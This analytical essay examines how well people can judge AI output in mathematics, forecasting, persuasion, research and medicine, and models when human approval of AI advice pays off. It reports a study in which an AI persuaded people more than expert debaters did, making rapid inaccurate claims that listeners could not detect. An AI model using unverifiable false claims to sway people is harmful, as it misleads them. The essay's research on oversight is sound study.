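Some real decisions come in large numbers. A company can show two versions of a web page to thousands of visitors and count who buys. Forecasting firms have a partial substitute for replay, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains. They wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of the information available before a past event, and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast. People can't practise this way because they can't choose to forget an outcome, such as an election result. However, information about the outcome can leak into the snapshot, so *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept such tests as proof that any bot equals the best human forecasters.

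Real domains therefore differ a great deal in what can settle whether an answer was good:

| Domain | What settles it | Main difficulty for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a machine-checked proof | A computer checks every step | Knowing that the theorem is the intended one |
| Forecasting | The event happens or it doesn't | Luck, unless there are hundreds of questions |
| Persuasion | Listeners' answers or donations change | A change of mind can be for the worse |
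| Research | Experts' opinions, and later work | Experts disagree with each other |

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot.

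In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. For many of the October results, the company also supplied versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone restates the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a computer accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

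A person can rely on Lean's verdict without understanding any of the steps between a proof's first line and its last. If a recognition test paired a valid Lean proof with a subtly broken one, everyone with the software would score 100%, however long the proofs were. Lean works like the rule for Nim, but it covers a far larger class of problems and a computer does the calculation.

The judge still has to understand the theorem, because if someone translates it into Lean incorrectly, Lean will accept a valid proof of a different statement. Checking that the two statements match is usually far easier than following the proof, though in specialised fields the definitions alone can be long. Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

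Most of the October manuscripts had no such check at first. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that Lean had verified 162 of them, or 22%, while Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The two figures are consistent if most families have one main result, since 42% of the 372 families is about 156. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

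Checking the rest depends on human readers, and the first two days gave a small sample of how well they do it. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The company had chosen these results for publication without noticing the error. But the error came to light within a day, and the flaws in a bad corporate strategy rarely emerge that quickly. A panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings, and experts may need months or years to review the most ambitious claims.

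OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, reports that the model produced the arguments, while the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions and took responsibility for their correctness. People can vouch for work they could not have found themselves, as Leike's principle predicts.

However, mathematics tests only one of the five differences from games, the unlimited choice of options. Nobody can list every possible argument for a theorem, so the options are as open as in politics. But the rules are complete, the goal is agreed, chance plays no part, and anyone can recheck the proof. The October results therefore suggest only that having unlimited options need not widen the recognition gap.

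### Forecasting and the limits of luck

Forecasters only partly know what causes the events they predict, but everybody agrees on how their forecasts scored. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup on questions such as how much crude oil will cost or whether a disease outbreak will spread. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

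One Cup is weak evidence about who forecasts best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the number of questions at about fifty per season. Suppose that every event has a true probability of 70%, that one forecaster always says 70% and that another always says 60%. A common way to score them is the squared distance between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the averages are

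better forecaster: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

worse forecaster: 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

On fifty independent questions, the better forecaster would come out ahead only about 78% of the time. A researcher would need about 660 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Cup uses a different scoring rule, but luck affects it in much the same way, and the winner of a field of hundreds probably had some good luck. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, recorded the standings sixteen days before the end. Human forecasters were second and third at that point, and they finished third and fourth.

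A separate Metaculus series compares teams of forecasters and has more questions. The spring 2026 tournament scored 173 bots on 297 questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the following season a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

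Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the professionals, by 12.08 points per question. Anyone who wants to use AI forecasts therefore has to recognise the good bots, which takes a long record of past results.

Some of the bots' accuracy may also come from other people's forecasts. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions on which people are betting real money, so the market price is itself a forecast. *The copier line* analysed 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than repeating the market price would have. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of entries tested. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts,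 so it has an interest in the matter, but *The copier line* cites the same figure.

Some bots have made money by betting against the market. One developer reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, and some of the best returns out of a huge number will owe a great deal to luck. His company's bot didn't make the top five in the Cup.

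According to a reader's quotation on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* treats their essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because a tie with ten professionals is consistent with the prediction.

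But the tie does not show that people are near the limit of what anyone can predict. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, if people are close to that limit, AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above human performance within a year or two, and otherwise they will keep improving. The change from spring to summer 2026 was about one point per question and not statistically significant. That is consistent with levelling off, but two seasons are too few to tell.

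None of these tournaments asked people to choose between two forecasts, so they measure how well forecasters produce good forecasts, not how well people recognise them. If AI forecasters do level off near the human level, they will produce few strong forecasts that people could fail to recognise. If they keep improving, anyone comparing a 70% forecast with a 60% one will face the same problem as the researcher who needs 660 questions. A bot's explanation of its reasoning helps only if better forecasts come with better explanations.

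### Persuasion and claims that come too fast to check

Persuasion can be tested thousands of times in a few weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

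The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers. These are the AI's leads over each group, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead | 95% confidence interval |
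|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Normally the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

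In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

This is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the forecasting results are. They had downplayed the value of speed outside games, but speed and length accounted for the whole lead over coached debaters in these conversations. Even AGI Friday, which doubted claims of superhuman persuasion, tentatively accepted persuasion as a meaningful test of their view.

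But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and neither experiment quite tests that. People sacrifice nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and although giving to charity costs money, they may be glad to have done it. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on new donations was undetectable after four and a half months. On their website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society interact, rather than any specific impact, so they could concede the point about persuasion and keep the rest.

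The listeners' responses matter more for recognition. The researchers checked the factual claims in the conversations and asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two kinds of claim were about as closely linked to changes of mind.

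Somebody could have looked up these claims, but the AI made about 37 of them per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a conversation of typical length, and nobody can check facts that fast while also reading and replying. So even when a problem is easy to check in principle, the recognition gap may be wide if the judge has no time or reason to check. Leike's principle assumes that the judge will check.

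Policy proposals have no agreed right answer, so the experiment did not test whether people could recognise the better one. It does show what would happen in such a test if only one side had an AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers assigned proposals without regard to their quality, so the AI would presumably win supporters for a weak plan about as easily as for a strong one.

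### Research that only experts can grade

No computer can check whether a piece of research was worth doing, so testers have to ask experts, but peer review is an unreliable standard for judging the answers. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to find better judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up their findings.

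On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The authors praised the literature reviews, and the agents handled all the engineering. But the reviewers found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, and one called it unscientific to draw a general negative conclusion from a few failed tests. Repeating one experiment with a different company's model gave similar results. Both models now have successors, and the researchers plan to test some of these newer models.

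A preference for work like their own is unlikely to explain why the authors gave such low scores, although they knew an AI had written the papers and each had already settled on a different approach. Separate AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. So the study shows mainly that these agents did not find good research, which means there was no strong work for a judge to overlook.

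It does show a failure of recognition, but by the AI agents. They began with hypotheses close to those the human authors had first tried, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. This is the sample-size problem again. An agent that tests a promising idea on too few cases will often discard it, and so will a faster or more knowledgeable agent unless it runs larger tests.

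The agents also had reviews from other AI programs, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. This record doesn't show whether the program had good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have had the same record. A recognition test avoids this problem by always including a stronger option. A tester could have shown the reviewers an agent's paper beside the original authors' paper, without saying which was which.

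Before the experiment, the researchers asked 12 of their collaborators to predict the results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and the agents resolved all but one. Even people who study AI agents for a living misjudged which part of the work would be difficult.

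### Experts' ratings of ideas, scored afterwards

In the closest thing to a recognition test for open-ended problems, experts rate ideas before anyone has tried them, and researchers then carry them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigning 43 researchers ideas that were either written by experts or generated by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

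Before the work began, reviewers rated the model's ideas above the experts'. Afterwards, ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared, and on many measures the experts' ideas scored higher.

People overrated these ideas, whereas they had underrated Move 37. A language model is trained on many successful proposals and can reproduce the features that reviewers usually take as signs of quality, so its weak ideas may be harder to spot than a person's. If so, the recognition gap outside games includes bad plans that people approve. However, the final scores were still opinions, and a good idea can fail because someone carried it out badly.

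In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts two research ideas with the same aim and asked which had performed better on standard tests. The ideas came from published papers, so the answers were based on known results, not opinion. Experts in language processing were right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss, which makes the recognition gap about 51 points. A language model trained on thousands of earlier pairs of ideas, with a tool for searching the literature, was right 64.4% of the time.

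Those percentages correspond to 22 correct answers out of 45 for the experts and 29 for the trained model. With so few pairs, the experts' true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Published ideas are also a difficult sample, because most ideas that failed outright never appear in a paper. Still, the model's score suggests that the descriptions contained usable clues that the experts seem to have missed.

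Neither study compared simple ideas with complicated ones, so neither can show whether the gap grows with complexity. That would be fairly easy to test with the pairs from published papers. A researcher could sort the pairs by how many interacting parts each idea has, match them for how far apart the two ideas' results were, and see whether experts do worse as the number of parts rises.

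## What the gap costs when a person must approve each decision

An expert who can't tell which of two research ideas is better does no damage in an experiment, but could do a lot if a company required their approval for every idea an AI proposed. The damage would depend on how often the AI is right, which mistakes the expert makes and how harmful those mistakes are.

### When review beats accepting everything

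Approval changes nothing when the person and the AI would do the same thing, so only their disagreements matter. Suppose that in these cases the AI is right with probability *q*. Following right advice gains *G* compared with the person's own choice, and following wrong advice loses *L*. The reviewer accepts right advice with probability *h* and wrong advice with probability *f*. The average results per disagreement are

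accept everything: *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*

review: *qhG* − (1 − *q*)*fL*

reject everything: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that review beats accepting everything only if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*L* > *q*(1 − *h*)*G*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents by rejecting wrong advice, and the right side is the gain the reviewer gives up by rejecting correct advice.

Take an AI that is right in 80% of disagreements, and a reviewer who accepts half of its right advice and a fifth of its wrong advice. Let *G* be 1. If wrong advice also costs 1, review yields

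0.8 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

while accepting everything yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. If wrong advice costs 10, review yields 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and accepting everything yields 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

| Cost of wrong advice | Accept everything | Review | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |

This reviewer judges 56% of the disagreements correctly, a recognition gap of 44 points. Because of that gap, review loses value in ordinary cases, though it still prevents large losses where errors are serious. But when wrong advice causes a loss of 10, the reviewer does no better than someone who ignores the AI. Review is the best of the three policies only when *L* is between 2.5 and 10 times *G*.

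For other reviewers, the range runs from *q*(1 − *h*)/((1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)) to *qh*/((1 − *q*)*f*). This range exists whenever *h* is greater than *f*, and disappears when they are equal. A reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong at all should therefore accept everything or reject everything, depending on the stakes.

A better AI moves the range upwards. If *q* rises from 80% to 95% and the reviewer doesn't improve, wrong advice has to do about 12 times as much harm as right advice does good before review is better than accepting everything.

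### What doctors do with right and wrong advice

The most direct estimates of *h* and *f* come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. This is close to a recognition test, except that the doctors knew which answer came from the AI.

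In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the doctor or the AI, but not both, was right at first. The AI was right in 171 of these, which makes *q* about 0.78. The doctors adopted its correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) and gave up their own correct answer in 17 of the other 48 (35%). They therefore judged about 64% of these disagreements correctly, a recognition gap of 36 points.

Reviewing the AI's answers raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the doctors would have done better still by accepting every answer. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's terms, the doctors achieved augmentation, where AI improves a person's results, but not synergy, where the person and AI together also outperform the AI alone.

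That comparison treats all errors as equally bad. The doctors rejected right advice 61 times and wrong advice 31 times, so their review would have been worthwhile if following wrong advice did at least twice as much harm as rejecting right advice. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 48 cases of wrong advice.

The doctors accepted both right and wrong advice more often when they thought that at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer. In those cases they accepted 77% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice, compared with 34% and 8% otherwise. They were therefore worse at telling right advice from wrong when it seemed well supported. However, the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

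Difficulty may have a similar effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. If so, complexity could widen the gap by raising *f* as well as lowering *h*, and review would offer less protection when people most need it.

Earlier trials measured overall performance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

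Later results were better. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI formed separate opinions, which the AI then compared. The clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

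Wrong AI advice can considerably worsen doctors' diagnoses, even when they have learned about its risks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. When the researchers put errors into the AI's advice on three of six cases, the doctors' average score fell by 14 points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them fell by an average of 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, so the scores of those who did probably fell further.

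But people who agree with an AI's wrong advice are not always deferring to it, because they often make the same mistake without its help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's suggestions with doctors who did not. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

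The studies above used written or simulated cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. About half of the 103 clinicians received automatic advice from GPT-4o. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated effect slightly favoured the AI, but chance could explain it.

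Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They judged about 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4%. This suggests that *h* may be much lower in a busy clinic than in an experiment. However, safe advice is not always better than the clinician's own plan, and the model does not account for advice that people follow only in part.

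Under a stricter arrangement, the AI would conduct the consultation and a doctor would authorise each diagnosis or treatment. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found that doctors supervising simulated consultations strongly preferred the AI's to those of clinicians working under the same rules. Their preference does not show how often they would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

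### A few decisions carry most of the gain

The model uses a single value for *G*, but some advice is worth far more than the rest. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* measured this with two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500. A full-strength copy chose a few of White's moves.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.51 |
| One move at a random point | 0.512 |
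| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

One well-timed move was worth more than five random ones. A score of 0.705 is equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points, and 0.822 to about 265. People convert advantages less reliably than engines do, so the study roughly estimates a score of 0.63 for humans with one well-timed move.

To decide when to help with a single move, the strong engine compares the gain from helping now with the best gain expected from waiting, and helps if the immediate gain is large enough. Under a simpler rule, it helps the first time the better move would raise the expected score by at least 0.205. The simpler rule gave an average score of 0.656.

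A reviewer's average acceptance rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose an engine makes ten correct recommendations, nine worth 0.01 each and one worth 0.19. A reviewer who accepts the nine and rejects the tenth has an *h* of 90% but gains only 0.09 of a possible 0.28, about a third. The study does not show whether people would reject the valuable moves, since no one had to approve a move. At a rating of 1500, many of these moves probably just avoid a blunder, and a player might immediately see why they are good.

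The value of advice also depends on who has to carry on afterwards. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Saumik Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared Stockfish's best move with the move that would give the best result if a person of a given rating played on. In simulations with a single intervention, the move chosen to suit the player did better by over two percentage points for players rated 800, and by about 0.3 for players rated 2400.

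The researchers then had 20 people play 600 games from positions where they expected a difference of at least 20 points. The moves that took human play into account did significantly better than Stockfish's for players rated below 2000, by more than 35 points for the weakest group, but no better for the strongest. The researchers imposed the moves, so the experiment measures the value of advice that people always follow. Even so, the results support the earlier suggestion that a weak player can be right to reject an engine's best move.

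In the simulations, Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the AI intervened often enough. The human-friendly moves were better for players rated 800 even when the AI chose up to half of the moves, but for players rated 2400 only when it chose up to about 5%.

Approving each move separately can also break up a plan. The earlier sharp move gives a 60% chance of winning if five exact moves follow and 30% otherwise. If the reviewer would have chosen differently each time and approves each move with probability 0.5, all five get through with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. The sharp move then gives about a 31% chance of winning, compared with 52% for the solid alternative. The reviewer should approve or reject such a plan as a whole, or ask for one that still works if a person takes over, a property Hamade and colleagues tried to build into their chess programs.

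### What to do when the advice cannot be judged directly

A reviewer who cannot judge a recommendation can still check the adviser's record on past cases. That record gives an estimate of *q*, and so a reason to accept or reject all recommendations of a certain kind. However, the estimate has to come from cases where the adviser and reviewer disagreed. The AI in the skin study was right in 87.5% of all decisions, but in only 78% of those where just one of the AI and the doctor was right. It also takes thousands of cases to detect small differences between advisers.

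Past cases are least useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters. After *n* decisions without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as right advice does good, accepting all advice is worthwhile only if disasters occur less than about once in 1,000 decisions. The reviewer would need around 3,000 comparable decisions without a disaster to be confident of that. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as death. A good record on routine cases may also be irrelevant to an unusual one.

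Trying the decision on a small scale reduces the loss if the advice is wrong. Return to the example where *q* is 0.8, *G* is 1 and *L* is 10, and suppose a company first applies the advice to a tenth of its shops. If the trial always reveals wrong advice and never stops right advice, the average result is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

compared with 0 for the reviewer. If the trial catches wrong advice only half the time, the average loss from wrong advice rises to 5.5 and the result falls to −0.3. The trial has to catch at least two thirds of the wrong advice to beat ignoring the AI.

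Small trials therefore work best when the harm would appear quickly. They mislead when a plan's drawbacks come early and its benefits late, as with AlphaZero's rook's pawn, because the reviewer will stop the plan too soon. They can also miss harm that appears only at full scale, such as when a price cut provokes competitors once every shop adopts it. Some decisions cannot be tested on a small scale, and others cannot be undone even at that scale.

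The reviewer can also ask how much better the recommended option is than the next best. If an engine rates two moves at 52.4% and 52.1%, the reviewer can choose the one they understand and lose almost nothing. Large differences show which decisions deserve more time, which matters when a few decisions account for most of the gain. For an irreversible decision, the reviewer should also ask how much better acting now is than waiting. If the difference is small, waiting keeps both options open.

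The difference is still the AI's own estimate, so an AI that misjudges an option will often misjudge that option's lead over the others too. An average can also hide a small chance of disaster. Two plans may have nearly the same expected profit although only one could bankrupt the company, so the reviewer should also ask about the worst plausible result.

An independent checker helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second AI also judges correctly 80% of the time, its errors are independent of the first AI's, and the reviewer follows advice only when the second AI approves. Right advice gets through in 64% of disagreements and wrong advice in 4%. With *L* at 10, the result is

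0.64 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.24

which is better than the human reviewer's 0. But if the second AI shares half of the first one's errors, wrong advice gets through in 12% of disagreements and the result falls to −0.56.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice on three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a checker, in the form of a traffic light based on ratings from three different AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two aids. It may also overstate how well the checker works, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones.

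An AI reviewer is more likely to share another AI's mistakes. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that an AI's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions came close to doctors' ratings, but it lists correlated errors as a risk when one AI evaluates another. In Go, the attack that beats KataGo also beats several other strong engines, so a reviewer who checked KataGo's move with one of them might get the same wrong answer twice.

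All four methods are weakest for decisions that are both rare and irreversible. A government considering war has few comparable cases, cannot fight a trial version first, and would consult advisers who had all studied the same few wars. Suppose its AI is right 99% of the time, and accepting right advice gains 1 unit while accepting wrong advice loses 1,000. Accepting everything yields an average of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, per decision. A reviewer who accepts half of the right advice and a fifth of the wrong advice yields about −1.5. Rejecting everything yields 0, so it is the best of the three policies even though the advice is nearly always right. It still forgoes the average gain of 0.99 per decision that a perfect judge could have kept.

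That calculation assumes that the government's own choice is safe. If refusing to act could also lead to disaster, rejecting the AI's advice is as much a gamble as accepting it, and the government has to estimate both risks.
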